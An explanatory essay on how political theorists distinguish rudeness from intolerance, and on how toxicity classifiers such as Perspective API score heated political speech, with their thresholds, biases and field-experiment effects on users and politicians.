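# Civility in democratic debate and the toxicity filtering of heated political speech

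## What do civility, incivility and toxicity mean?

Deliberative democracy is the view that laws gain their legitimacy from public argument in which citizens give reasons and listen to each other's. Its theorists ask participants to treat each other with respect, a demand usually called civility. Much political argument now takes place online, where companies use software to measure something that sounds similar. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, usually from 0 to 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. More than 1,000 partners have used it, in 18 languages and almost two billion times a day, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026, under the timetable in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.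 Its influence will probably last longer, because Jigsaw has published training data and benchmarks, and other developers have built similar tools.

### Politeness and respect

"Civility" has two senses in everyday English, which cause much of the confusion in the research. The first, politeness, means following the manners of a time and place, such as avoiding swearing and raised voices. The second, deliberative civility, means treating others in a political debate as equals who deserve respect, whatever the tone of the disagreement.

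Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, distinguished politeness, which she defined as a matter of etiquette, from civility, which she defined as respect for the collective traditions of democracy. Earlier writers had mostly judged civility by etiquette, which she thought was a mistake because etiquette tends to make political talk reserved and tepid. She studied Usenet, a network of text-only discussion groups older than social media, at the time of the Kosovo crisis. Two coders read 268 messages from ten political newsgroups. They counted a message as impolite if it contained, for instance, name-calling, vulgarity or sarcasm, and as uncivil if its author threatened democracy, threatened other people's rights or used stereotypes.

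The coders found 59 impolite messages (22%) and 38 uncivil ones (14%). About 8% of all the messages were uncivil but polite. One of these was a long, carefully argued manifesto for white supremacy that contained no rude words. Papacharissi called this manner "impeccable incivility" and found it more alarming than swearing. People who had been rude in the heat of an argument often apologized later in the thread, but those who posted uncivil messages never did.

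Her percentages call for some caution because stereotyping turned up in 28 of the 38 uncivil messages, and the coding scheme allowed even a label as mild as "liberal" to count as a stereotype. Only 11 messages threatened anyone's rights. The study shows well enough that bad manners and disrespect for equals can occur separately, but it gives only a rough idea of how often they do.

### The trouble with the word "incivility"

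Papacharissi considers incivility a serious matter and does not count coarse language as part of it. Other researchers use the word for coarse language itself. Rossini, in *Beyond Incivility*, agrees with Papacharissi about what endangers democracy but calls it intolerance. A comment is intolerant if its substance derogates or silences people because of who they are, or attacks their rights. Rossini uses "incivility" to describe a comment's tone.

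Rossini's definition lets us test a comment by removing the vulgar word or the insult. If the comment still makes the same point, the fault was one of tone. One of her examples of intolerance is the claim that people on welfare should lose the vote, which would be intolerant however politely it was worded, because its point is to exclude people.

Her coders applied the scheme to 12,330 Brazilian comments on political news stories from 2015, taken from Facebook and from news sites. They marked 37.8% of the comments as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Of the intolerant comments, 48% were civil in tone; of the uncivil ones, only 10.8% were intolerant. Anyone who had searched these comments for rudeness would have caught about half of the intolerance, and nearly nine-tenths of the catch would have been something else. (The news sites moderated their comments, so the figures describe what moderators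 had let stand.)

Muddiman (2017), in *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*, drew a different distinction, between personal and public incivility. The personal level covers insults, swearing and shouting, while the public level covers breaches of the norms of political process, such as refusing to compromise or misleading the public. She asked 258 Americans, and later another 1,024, to rate short descriptions of political conduct from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). Both groups rated both kinds of conduct as uncivil and the personal kind as more uncivil, by 3.64 to 3.37 in the larger study. None of the descriptions involved a proposal to take away anyone's rights, so her public level is not the same as intolerance.

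*A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* (Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues, 2024), a later study in which crowd workers labeled some 13,000 political tweets, nonetheless uses "public-level incivility" and "intolerance" as synonyms. It also counts hostility to a whole party as intolerance: one of the examples given to the workers calls Democrats enemies of the country. Muddiman's participants, on the other hand, put a comparison of opponents to Hitler and the Nazis in the same cluster as ordinary insults. Either reading is defensible. Accusing millions of voters of treason, if meant literally, denies them a legitimate place in politics, but people also say such things as abuse and expect nothing to come of it.

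Rossini holds that intolerant expressions leave less room for interpretation than uncivil ones, which would make intolerance a firmer category. The responses of the workers in the study by Pendzel and colleagues did not confirm this.

Pairs of workers agreed less on intolerance (0.54) than on impoliteness (0.63), on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This modest gap disappeared when Pendzel and colleagues compared the workers' majority labels with a specialist's.

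In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia define incivility as a breach of politeness that people also judge inappropriate, and conclude that it exists only as a perception, which shifts with the setting. In February 2024 they showed 1,884 Americans invented candidates who insulted or ridiculed an opponent. They expected people to be more lenient towards aggressive candidates and in campaigns already full of insults, but respondents were harsher in both cases. The argument is persuasive for rude expression but does not extend to intolerance, since a proposal to strip people of the vote would, if adopted, do so however the audience felt about it.

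Philosophers also use "civility" in another sense. John Rawls's "duty of civility" is a duty to justify laws with reasons all citizens could accept, and it has little to do with tone. The empirical studies use the terms roughly as follows.

| Study | Rude or insulting tone | Refusing to cooperate or compromise | Attacks on equal standing or rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papacharissi | impoliteness | impoliteness | incivility |
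| Muddiman | personal-level incivility | public-level incivility | not tested |
| Rossini | incivility | no separate category | intolerance |
| Pendzel and colleagues | impoliteness | no separate category | intolerance, or public-level incivility |

From here on, "incivility" means rude expression, such as profanity, insults and outrage. "Intolerance" means speech that denies people equal standing or rights, or is meant to exclude them, whatever its tone.

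### Toxicity as an effect on readers

Jigsaw, in Perspective API's *How it Works*, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make somebody leave the conversation. The definition describes the comment and predicts its effect on readers, but the score only estimates how many readers would perceive the comment as toxic, not how severe it is. A score of 0.8 means an estimated eight in ten would. Perspective API also has separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and "identity attack", which is the closest of these to intolerance, but toxicity is its main score.

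The choice makes sense given what Jigsaw set out to prevent. Jigsaw argues that toxic speech makes people less likely to take part online and silences marginalized people most. Site operators who want to keep their commenters have good reason to find out which comments drive them away.

Respect, however, concerns how one person treats another, and an audience's reaction does not settle that. In a forum with no members from a particular minority, a proposal to take away that minority's vote may drive nobody out, and may even be applauded, but it still denies them equal standing. Conversely, a single swear word about fishing quotas might make everyone leave a forum of retired diplomats without wronging anyone. The two standards often agree, as with racial abuse, which drives people away and also denies their equality.

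Readers' reactions also depend on their party loyalties, so predicting them requires knowing which readers are involved. In Muddiman's smaller study, participants gave the same conduct an average rating of 2.90 when it came from their own party's side and 3.35 when it came from the other.

### Four sentences on two axes

The tone of a message is best judged separately from whether it respects people's equal standing. In *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, Rossini and Vaccari (2025) apply this distinction in a four-country experiment that varies a message's tone independently of the kind of intolerance it contains. The four sentences below are invented examples, each with a short name for later reference.

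| Name | Invented sentence | Tone | Equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sentence | "This housing policy is complete bullshit and it's screwing everyone who rents." | rude | untouched |
| Vote sentence | "With great respect to our Muslim neighbours, I think it would be wiser if they no longer voted." | courteous | denied |
| Identity sentence | "I am a gay Black man and I teach at the local school." | neutral | untouched |
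| Bus sentence | "A man on the bus told me that Black people are animals, and nobody said a word." | plain, but repeats abuse | defended |

The policy sentence is uncivil but not intolerant, and the vote sentence is intolerant but not uncivil. In the identity sentence, the speaker makes no claim about anyone else but uses identity terms, which are words that name social groups. The bus sentence is harder to classify because its most hateful words come from someone the speaker is accusing, so a reader has to notice who is speaking to whom.

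Personal insults are harder to classify than any of these. Calling a fellow commenter an idiot shows contempt for one opponent without denying anyone's rights. Papacharissi treats name-calling as a matter of manners, while theorists in the tradition of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate, count disrespect for a participant as incivility.

### Where a classifier acts, and what a threshold does

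A classifier can act at four points:

- On a platform, it scores the posts that people write, and the site may then warn the author, alert a moderator, hide the post or reject it.
- Before a language model learns anything, a pretraining filter removes documents from the text it will learn from.
- While a language model is in use, a classifier can steer it away from certain outputs or block them.
- In testing, researchers score a model's outputs in order to grade it or compare it with others.

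Filtering mistakes differ in kind depending on where the filter is applied. A commenter may notice and complain if their post is removed, but nobody is likely to notice that a document is missing from a training set.

At each point somebody has to turn a score into a decision, usually by choosing a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents a plug-in for news sites' comment software that rejects comments scoring above 0.8 unless the site sets a different threshold.

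Suppose that a site receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic by its own moderators' judgement. At a threshold of 0.8 the software flags 60 comments: 50 toxic ones and 10 harmless ones. Those 10 are false positives, texts that the filter flags although they do not belong to the category it is meant to catch. The other 50 toxic comments get through. If the site lowers the threshold to 0.5, the software might flag 120 comments, 80 toxic and 40 harmless. It now misses only 20 toxic comments, at the price of four times as many false positives. (The numbers are made up, but the trade-off is general.)

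Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what the filter is meant to remove. Flagging the policy sentence is correct if the filter is meant to remove rude comments, but an error if it is meant to remove intolerance. A filter for intolerance also makes an error if it lets the vote sentence through.

An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. In the example, the filter removes 40 of the 900 harmless comments at the lower threshold, or 4.4%. Suppose members of one minority wrote 50 of those 900 comments, and 20 of the 40 removed comments were theirs. They would lose 40% of their harmless comments, while everyone else would lose 2.4%. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that, in an early test, Perspective API gave a score of 32% to a sentence in which a Black woman agrees with the previous comment, and 3% when the speaker is a French man.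 Neither sentence would reach a threshold of 0.8, but a site that set its threshold at 0.3 would reject the Black woman's comment and publish the French man's.

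## Does democratic debate need a civil tone?

A news site may reject rude comments because they drive readers away. If its owners say they are protecting democratic debate, they need to argue that citizens cannot debate as equals without a civil tone. Philosophers disagree about this. Some think manners are important because respect does little good unless others can see it. Others think rules about tone have mostly protected people who had no cause for anger.

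### Respect that other people can see

The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argued in 2000 that civility is a kind of communication in which a person displays respect, tolerance or consideration for others. She thought that having these attitudes, or even acting on them, is not enough. *Civility* (Love, 2017), a thesis that explains Calhoun's view in order to challenge it, repeats her example of a man who walks carefully around his neighbor's lawn while sarcastically telling him not to worry about his precious grass. The man is uncivil even though he respects his neighbor's wishes.

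A display of respect works only if the other person recognizes it, so Calhoun ties civility to a "common language" of words and gestures that a society already treats as respectful. Someone who sees bluntness as the sincerest form of respect will still offend strangers by being blunt, and in Calhoun's view he has been uncivil to them whatever he intended. Perspective API likewise scores comments regardless of what the writer meant.

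Outward signs of respect matter because people rely on them to learn whether others respect them. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) build on Calhoun and list several benefits of civil speech. It lets people with different beliefs cooperate on practical matters, makes violent confrontation less likely and supports citizens' self-esteem. They take the last point from the philosopher Sarah Buss, who argues that a person who doubts that others consider her worthy of respect tends to doubt whether her own plans are worth carrying out.

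Calhoun thinks we owe civility even to people whose moral views we deplore. In *Moral Aims*, a review of Calhoun's collected essays, Norlock explains that if everyone withheld civility from those they judged to be wrong, we would have to give up hope of working out our differences. Olberding reaches a similar conclusion in *20 Theses Regarding Civility* on the grounds that we rarely know enough about other people to give courtesy only to those who deserve it. Norlock is only partly persuaded, because she worries that continuing to respect people who refuse to live on equal terms with others may shift the standard of what is right.

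Calhoun does limit the duty of civility to open disputes. Once a society has agreed that a view is intolerable, its members no longer owe that view a civil response. Love considers this dangerous, since societies can agree on the wrong thing. In a country where nearly everyone found votes for women intolerable, Calhoun's rule would excuse people from being civil to suffragists, whose arguments the country most needed to hear.

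Love's own definition drops the common language. He thinks we are civil when we dispute people's ideas in ways that respect their worth as persons. Citizens may attack a policy as fiercely as they like, but may not mock its supporters or call them names. Love argues that mockery discourages people from explaining what they believe and why, though his evidence is mostly his own experience.

This fits democratic argument better than Calhoun's definition because it separates the person from the idea, but it is harder for an outsider to apply. Love imagines a woman in a dictatorship visiting her neighbors. Custom requires her to bless the dictator at the door, but she cannot bring herself to do it, so she bows and thanks her hosts instead. Her neighbors could ask what she meant, but a moderator with only a transcript would see just a breach of custom.

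### Fair procedures and shared reasons

Much of the theory behind deliberative democracy concerns fair and honest participation rather than manners. Jürgen Habermas described an ideal speech situation against which we can measure real debates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize its four conditions: the debate excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, all participants have an equal voice, they are free to speak their honest opinion without deceiving others or themselves, and the procedure involves no coercion.

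None of the four mentions tone. A noisy tenants' meeting could nearly satisfy them. A courteous housing committee that never invites the tenants would fail the first. Tone matters indirectly, when abuse or threats frighten people into silence, denying them an equal voice.

John Rawls's duty of civility concerns the reasons citizens offer each other, not their tone, when they decide constitutional questions or matters of basic justice. A believer may argue from scripture as long as she also offers, in due course, reasons that people of other faiths could share. Swearing would not violate this duty, but appealing only to revelation would, however softly she spoke. Rawls insisted that the duty was moral, not legal, because a law enforcing it would conflict with freedom of speech.

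A classifier that detects rudeness would therefore do little to help a platform uphold these standards. The platform would have to find out who was missing from the conversation, or assess the quality of people's reasons.

### Norms for conversational agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the norms for conversational agents, such as ChatGPT, should depend on the purpose of the conversation. Scientists talk to advance knowledge, so accuracy matters most. In private storytelling, a demand for civility fits poorly. Citizens talk to manage their differences and cooperate in public life, and for this purpose the two consider civility a key virtue. Their cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day because it produced obscene and inflammatory messages.

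Democratic theorists differ over how much civility citizens owe one another. Liberals who see politics as adding up individual interests put few limits on speech, while republicans (in the philosophical sense, people who stress the common good) put more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say both accept a minimum that rules out insults, threats and deliberate sabotage of public discussion. They argue that toxic speech violates civility, and that this explains why engineers prioritize reducing it. An agent that takes part in public life should show by the way it talks that everyone who uses it deserves respect.

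Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give a warning that weakens this argument. What counts as civil varies with time and place, and some conventions express no real respect. Racist or caste-based societies, for example, may require people at the bottom to humble themselves as a matter of good manners. They therefore recommend conventions that stay close to the values behind civility. It is hard to know when a toxicity score does this, because a score based on readers' reactions will reflect those readers' conventions. Their argument justifies reducing toxic speech insofar as it is disrespectful, but how much of the speech a classifier flags is disrespectful remains an open question.

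Chatbots also differ from citizens because they are not moral agents, at least not yet. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view, they therefore have no right to free speech, and nobody has to tolerate the opinions they appear to hold. This makes restricting a chatbot's output much easier to justify than deleting a person's comment.

However, a tenant who asks a chatbot to help her write a furious letter to the council is exercising her own freedom of speech, and a filter that tones the letter down affects her. The argument also does not justify applying the same filter to human users' posts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the speech of artificial agents influences the conventions people maintain among themselves. If they are right, agents that follow too narrow a standard of civility could spread that standard to people.

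### Who gets to sound reasonable

The American political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young objected in the 1990s that deliberation favors people who already have the most influence. In *Against Deliberation*, Sanders (1997) worried about who gets a hearing, though she admitted that it seems irrational to object to people giving reasons. She drew on studies of American juries, in which white, male and better-educated jurors tended to talk more and have more influence.

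A jury like this may be perfectly polite. Calm, well-organized argument is a skill that people have unequal chances to learn, and audiences recognize it more quickly in some speakers than in others. Better manners would not fix this, and deliberation among unequal people may even make matters worse by making the result look fair. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without first having to find common ground.

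Young wanted to widen the range of accepted speech. Evergreen State College's *Elements of communicative democracy* quotes her proposal to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to critical argument, because they help people who share few assumptions talk to each other. Greeting covers the courtesies with which people acknowledge one another before they argue, so her proposal included politeness. She objected that theorists treated a cool, impersonal style as neutral and "denigrated" emotional and figurative language, as quoted in Evergreen State College's *Rhetoric*.

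Young also criticized the idea that citizens must set aside their particular loyalties when they deliberate, which she traced in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* to the republican ideal of a common good. Someone who applied this idea strictly might find the sentence "I am a gay Black man and I teach at the local school" out of place in a debate about schools. For Young it would be a useful contribution, because the others would learn what position he is speaking from.

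Defenders of deliberation reply that stories and emotional appeals have a place in politics but cannot replace reasons, since a moving story may support a bad law. That seems right, but it concerns how to justify laws and is not a reason to exclude stories from debate.

When people respond to a complaint by criticizing the way someone made it, activists call this tone policing. Hemphill (2018), in *More Specificity, More Attention to Social Context*, applied the charge to online moderation. Hemphill studies harassment and wants to reduce it, because it silences women and minorities in particular. She nonetheless calls the blocking of profanity an abuse of power, one that falls hardest on people whose experience of oppression gives them good reason to be emotional. She concedes that profanity is a strong predictor of unwanted content. But the same swear word can appear in a threat of violence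 and in the victim's response to it, and most classifiers cannot tell the two apart. (How often classifiers wrongly flag marginalized people is a separate, factual question.)

Some people offend on purpose. Mark Díaz and colleagues, whom Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite, describe offensive speech as a practice of resistance. Members of queer communities, for example, may use it to defy oppressive social norms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar allowance for satirists who break the rules of debate to expose hypocrisy. In such cases, removing the rudeness would remove part of the message, because someone who rejects respectability in respectable language still partly conforms to it.

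Marxist-feminist critics of moderation make a more radical proposal. They want platforms to pursue what the philosopher Nancy Fraser calls participatory parity, which means that everyone can take part in public life as a peer, instead of civility. Platforms would then protect angry speech by marginalized people and might remove coded attacks on them, even attacks that follow the site's rules. In the critics' view, campaigners for migrants swearing at a nationalist politician is not equivalent to his supporters using the same words against migrants.

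These critics take power into account, which a filter that analyzes only the words cannot do. But to follow their advice, a platform would have to know or guess who is speaking, and the critics acknowledge that this endangers privacy and invites impersonation. The platform would also have to decide which groups count as marginalized, which is often what the two sides are arguing about.

### Anger that fits the facts

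In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) defends anger itself. She begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and William F. Buckley, a conservative editor. Baldwin said that he had picked the cotton and built the railroads under someone else's whip, for nothing. Buckley barely denied the injustice. He asked what good came of dwelling on it, and warned that white Americans would fight back if it came to a confrontation.

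Srinivasan calls this kind of reply the counterproductivity critique. For the sake of argument, she grants its factual premise that anger generally makes things worse for the people who are angry, but she objects that the critique changes the subject. If an unfaithful lover tells you not to be angry because it will only make him cheat more, he may be right about that, but he has not shown that your anger is mistaken.

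Anger is apt, in her terms, if it responds to a genuine moral violation that the angry person knows about, is motivated by that violation, and is proportionate to it. She argues that feeling an injustice has a value of its own, distinct from knowing about it, just as seeing a painting's beauty differs from knowing of it on good authority. People who express anger also call on others to share their judgement. Victims of injustice who must choose between apt anger and their own interests therefore suffer a second wrong, which she calls affective injustice.

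Srinivasan rejects the reply that people are free to feel as angry as they like, provided they speak calmly. She argues that for many people a raised voice is part of being angry, and that stinging rhetoric was part of it for a speaker like Baldwin. People from other cultures may be angry without showing any of these signs, but someone cannot change her upbringing in the middle of an argument. Srinivasan does not extend this defense to violence, which she considers wrong regardless of its consequences. Her argument has less force for written comments than for speech, because a commenter can reread her words before posting them, and rephrasing one sentence is easier than staying calm while someone is insulting her.

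The argument does not justify every angry comment either. Anger is apt only if a wrong has occurred, and political opponents usually disagree about that. A landlord and a tenant may both be furious about the same housing law, and a moderator who wanted to allow only apt anger would first have to decide which of them was right. A classifier cannot determine this from the text. A platform that wants to stay neutral on the law should tolerate anger from both.

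People on both sides also have their own reason for restraint. Incivility can communicate outrage and alarm, as Olberding observes, but listeners stop responding to it when they hear it constantly.

### Adversaries and enemies

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the hope that good deliberation would bring citizens to a consensus. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, argued that no procedure can remove the conflict between "us" and "them" from politics. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, says her main complaint about Rawls and Habermas is that they refuse to acknowledge this. She wants democracies to use political passion instead of trying to calm it. The aim is to turn enemies, whom people want to destroy, into adversaries, whose ideas they fight but whose right to defend those ideas they accept. Mouffe calls this agonistic pluralism,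 after the Greek word for a contest.

Agonistic democracy has a limit, though it may sound like a license for abuse. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe writes that those who reject the shared basis of pluralist democracy cannot take part in the contest, and that no democracy can avoid the question of where pluralism ends. Like Rossini's distinction between incivility and intolerance, her limit depends on whether speakers accept other people's standing, not on their tone. But it is vague in borderline cases, and a moderator could not use it to decide whether someone who calls a whole party traitors has crossed it.

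### Minimal civility and personal insults

Teresa Bejan, also a political theorist, proposes a lower standard in her book *Mere Civility* (2017). Her model is Roger Williams, the 17th-century founder of Providence, Rhode Island, who considered most of his neighbors' religions damnable and told them so, but still wanted to live alongside them and keep arguing. Mere civility is the minimum of decent behavior that makes this possible, and people can practice it grudgingly, without esteem for their opponents. Bejan prefers it to more demanding ideals because those tempt people to dismiss opponents as uncivil when they merely find them disagreeable.

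This meets much of the critics' complaint, since it requires neither calm nor polish. It still relies on conventions, though. Language that Williams's opponents tolerated might end a conversation elsewhere, so even a minimum depends partly on the audience. Some readers of Bejan have objected that constructive disagreement takes much more than mere civility. They are probably right, but the objection matters more to teachers and chairs of meetings than to filter designers, because a filter cannot make people listen.

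Critics of tone policing have a weaker case when they defend personal insults than when they defend rude words about policies. Rossini's scheme treats both as matters of tone, but someone who responds to an argument by calling the speaker an idiot implies that her arguments need no answer, and so denies her equal standing in the debate. A defense of civility in The Philosophers' Magazine goes further, treating insult and abuse as ways to browbeat people into agreement, which makes them closer to force than to persuasion.

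Repetition also matters, because a hundred insults a day aimed at the same councillor may push her out of politics, and Habermas's condition of an equal voice then fails. Surveys and experiments would have to show how far hostile speech drives people away. The critics cannot easily dismiss this concern, because Hemphill herself holds that harassment does most to silence the people she wants to protect.

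### What each view would let a filter remove

Most of these philosophers were not writing about software, and a citizen's duty to be civil does not by itself give a website the right to delete uncivil speech. Even if a platform adopted one of their views as its rule, it would have no good reason to remove the identity sentence, which insults nobody, or the bus sentence, which repeats a racist remark to condemn it.

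The views differ on the other two examples. The policy sentence calls a housing policy "complete bullshit", and the vote sentence politely suggests that Muslims should stop voting. The verdicts below are inferences from each position.

| View | What a filter may remove | Policy sentence | Vote sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun | speech that the society recognizes as disrespectful | depends on the forum's conventions | remove, if readers see past the courteous opening |
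| Habermas | speech that excludes or coerces participants | keep | keep and answer, unless it drives Muslims out |
| Rawls | nothing, since the duty is moral and not legal | keep | keep, although it breaches the duty |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | insults, threats and discriminatory messages from a chatbot | probably keep | remove |
| Young and Sanders | nothing on grounds of tone alone | keep | its courtesy is no defense; removal is left open |
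| Srinivasan | nothing merely because it is angry | keep | no verdict, since anger is not the issue |
| Mouffe | denials of an adversary's right to take part | keep | may remove |
| Participatory parity | speech that shuts marginalized people out | keep | remove |
| Bejan | conduct that makes further conversation impossible | keep | probably keep and answer |

Only Calhoun's view gives a platform much reason to remove the policy sentence, and then only where local convention treats swearing as an affront to the reader. The disagreement about the vote sentence is more fundamental. Rawls and Bejan would leave it up because they distrust suppressing opinions, even those hostile to equality, while the advocates of parity think that leaving it up already disadvantages Muslims. A filter for rudeness serves neither side because it does not flag the sentence.

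Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would keep insults aimed at a person out of a chatbot's replies, Love considers them uncivil whatever the target believes, and Habermas's conditions count against them when they silence someone. A platform that removed persistent personal abuse could therefore appeal to several of these views, including some that would protect the policy sentence.

Calhoun's account also suggests a milder use for a toxicity score than deleting comments. If people can be uncivil without intending it, a commenter who sees a warning before posting may learn something about how others will read her words, and she can still post them.

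## What does hostile speech do to political discussion?

A site that deletes hostile comments, or warns people before they post them, assumes that such comments do damage. Jigsaw, for example, defines a toxic comment as one that is likely to make somebody leave the discussion. Supporters of filtering also say that hostility breeds more hostility and silences the people it targets. Researchers have tested all three claims. The evidence that toxic comments make people leave is weak, and the evidence for the other two claims is better, partly because people who read abuse aimed at others behave differently from people who receive it.

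### Hiding toxic posts from readers

The most direct test is to hide toxic posts and observe what people do. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 social media users in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at Americans. All installed a browser extension that for two weeks only recorded what they saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants. "Toxic" meant a score above 0.3 on Detoxify, an open-source classifier that the company Unitary trained on data from Jigsaw. The extension closed the gaps left by hidden content, and nobody had told the participants that the study was about toxicity.

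The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms would have shown, which cut the average toxicity of what participants saw by 73%. Participants spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook (9.2%) and 0.6 minutes less on YouTube (6.8%), though they should have stayed longer if toxicity drives readers away. Their time on Twitter did not clearly change. On Facebook they also went through 23% fewer posts and comments, even counting the hidden ones. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

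A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests that curiosity is part of the reason. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, though they did not necessarily enjoy them. Some participants saw a hateful post without profanity. They found it less entertaining than a similar harmless post, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read such posts again. Others saw a profane post that was not hateful. They found it more entertaining than its harmless counterpart and wanted about as much money to read such posts again. Readers therefore reacted differently to something close to intolerance than to mere incivility, but a single toxicity score does not separate the two.

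Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite the field experiment as evidence that Jigsaw's definition rests on a doubtful premise. They add that hostility towards the other side is the strongest predictor of how often people share a post on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies. They argue that the same comment repels some readers and engages others, so a definition cannot treat the comment's effect as a property of the text.

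That is a fair criticism, but time spent on a site is a poor measure of participation. Jigsaw asked its annotators whether a comment might make them leave a discussion or give up on sharing their perspective, and someone can scroll through a quarrel for an hour without contributing. In the experiment, removing toxic posts did not clearly change participants' combined number of posts, reposts and reactions on Twitter, and may have slightly reduced it on Facebook. However, the participants were heavy users of these platforms, so the sample did not include people whom hostility had already driven away. Six weeks is also a short time for those people to hear that the platforms have improved.

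Filtering may not even make readers feel better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, 2026) ran a similar experiment, partly funded by Jigsaw, on 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For six weeks, their extension hid posts that scored above 0.33 on Perspective API. On standard questionnaires, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations.

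Seeing fewer posts does not explain this, because some members of the control group lost a similar share of harmless posts and their mental health did not change. The researchers think the harm arises because toxic posts often come from people the reader knows, so hiding them removes part of the reader's social life. The harm was indeed greater for participants whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. The result is evidence against the assumption that readers are always better off without toxic posts, but one such result is not enough to base a policy on. The researchers do not conclude that moderation is harmful overall, and they cite other research that links online hate speech to violence against minorities.

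### How hostility spreads

The case for filtering is stronger for its effect on what people write. In the first of the two experiments, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also scored the participants' own posts and comments, which the extension did not alter. Among participants who saw less toxicity, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no clear effect on YouTube. The absolute changes were small because most people's posts already score low. On Twitter, the average fell by about 0.02 from about 0.07.

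Kim, Guess and colleagues found the same effect in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* by adding hostile comments instead of removing them. They use "incivility" and "toxicity" interchangeably for insults, profanity, and racist and sexist terms. In autumn 2018 they asked 2,200 Americans, a sample resembling the national population, to comment on three Facebook posts from news outlets. For some posts, chosen at random, participants first saw the two real comments with the most likes.

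When those comments were very toxic, scoring about 0.9 on Perspective API, participants' own comments averaged 0.33 instead of 0.21, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Fairly civil comments had no significant effect. Neither kind changed how willing participants said they were to comment.

Both teams used a classifier to measure the outcome, and classifiers respond strongly to profanity, so some of what spread may have been swearing. Kim and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings and a dictionary of rude words and found strong correlations with both, so it is fairly safe to say that the comments became ruder. These checks don't show that people became more willing to deny others their rights, and Kim and colleagues say their findings may not apply to intolerance.

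To find out how typical online commenters are, the researchers also collected 6.5 million comments on 11,305 Facebook posts that 33 news outlets published over eleven days in October 2018. These comments had an average toxicity of 0.330, compared with 0.186 for those that survey participants wrote about articles from the same collection. People who judge the American public by its comment sections will therefore think it is more hostile than it is.

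Kim and colleagues attribute toxic political comments mainly to self-selection. In three national surveys, people who often comment on politics were more interested in it than those who never do, more strongly attached to a party and more polarized in their opinions. But self-selection can only be part of the explanation, because the comments frequent commenters wrote for a survey task were only slightly more toxic than those of people who never comment, and much milder than real comments on Facebook. People may well restrain themselves more when writing for a survey company than in a live argument.

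On Facebook, more toxic comments received more likes, up to a toxicity score of about 0.53, above which likes declined. Facebook often displayed the most-liked comments first, which favored comments that were hostile but not extreme. Readers who saw hostile comments wrote more hostile ones themselves. A platform could weaken this cycle without deleting anything if it stopped ranking comments by likes.

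### People who receive the abuse

The participants in these experiments mostly read hostility directed at other people. Politicians are targets themselves, and much of the research on how they respond concerns women. According to ALIGN (2026), a research platform on gender norms, women in politics face sexualized harassment more often than men do. Women politicians from New Zealand to Brazil report rape threats, pornographic deepfakes, threats to their families and the publication of their private details. Women who belong to a racial or sexual minority are especially likely to face such attacks.

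Some politicians who face abuse leave politics. *Experiences of online hate and abuse among women in politics* (2025), from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, draws on research with 23 British politicians. Some of them said that abuse had contributed to their own withdrawal from political life or that of people they knew. In Ireland, one in five women politicians who responded to a study described in IPS Journal had considered quitting because of online harassment.

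Hostile speech more often leads its targets to say less than to leave politics. The German broadcaster DW reported that, among people in political work who had experienced digital violence, 66% of the women and 53% of the men had restricted their use of social media afterwards. Some had changed their tone and content, thought about making fewer public appearances or taken a break from politics. A study of Brazil's 2022 elections by Luise Koch and colleagues concluded that online misogyny silences female candidates, according to the Technical University of Munich.

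The losses are hardest to count among people who have not yet started a career. The University of Basel's *Online abuse pushes women out of politics* reports that young women say they think longer about their posts or avoid political statements altogether. Transforming Society describes others who prefer political jobs behind the scenes, which protects them but makes it harder to build a profile or meet voters. Women of colour in that account expected a "double load" of attacks on both their sex and their race.

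Most of this evidence comes from people's own accounts. A politician who resigns usually has several reasons, and those with the worst experiences may be the most likely to answer a survey about abuse. Few of the findings include a comparison group, so they do not show how many people would have stayed if nobody had abused them. But it would be unreasonable to dismiss these accounts because they are not experiments, since researchers cannot ethically send rape threats to randomly chosen candidates, and similar accounts come from several countries.

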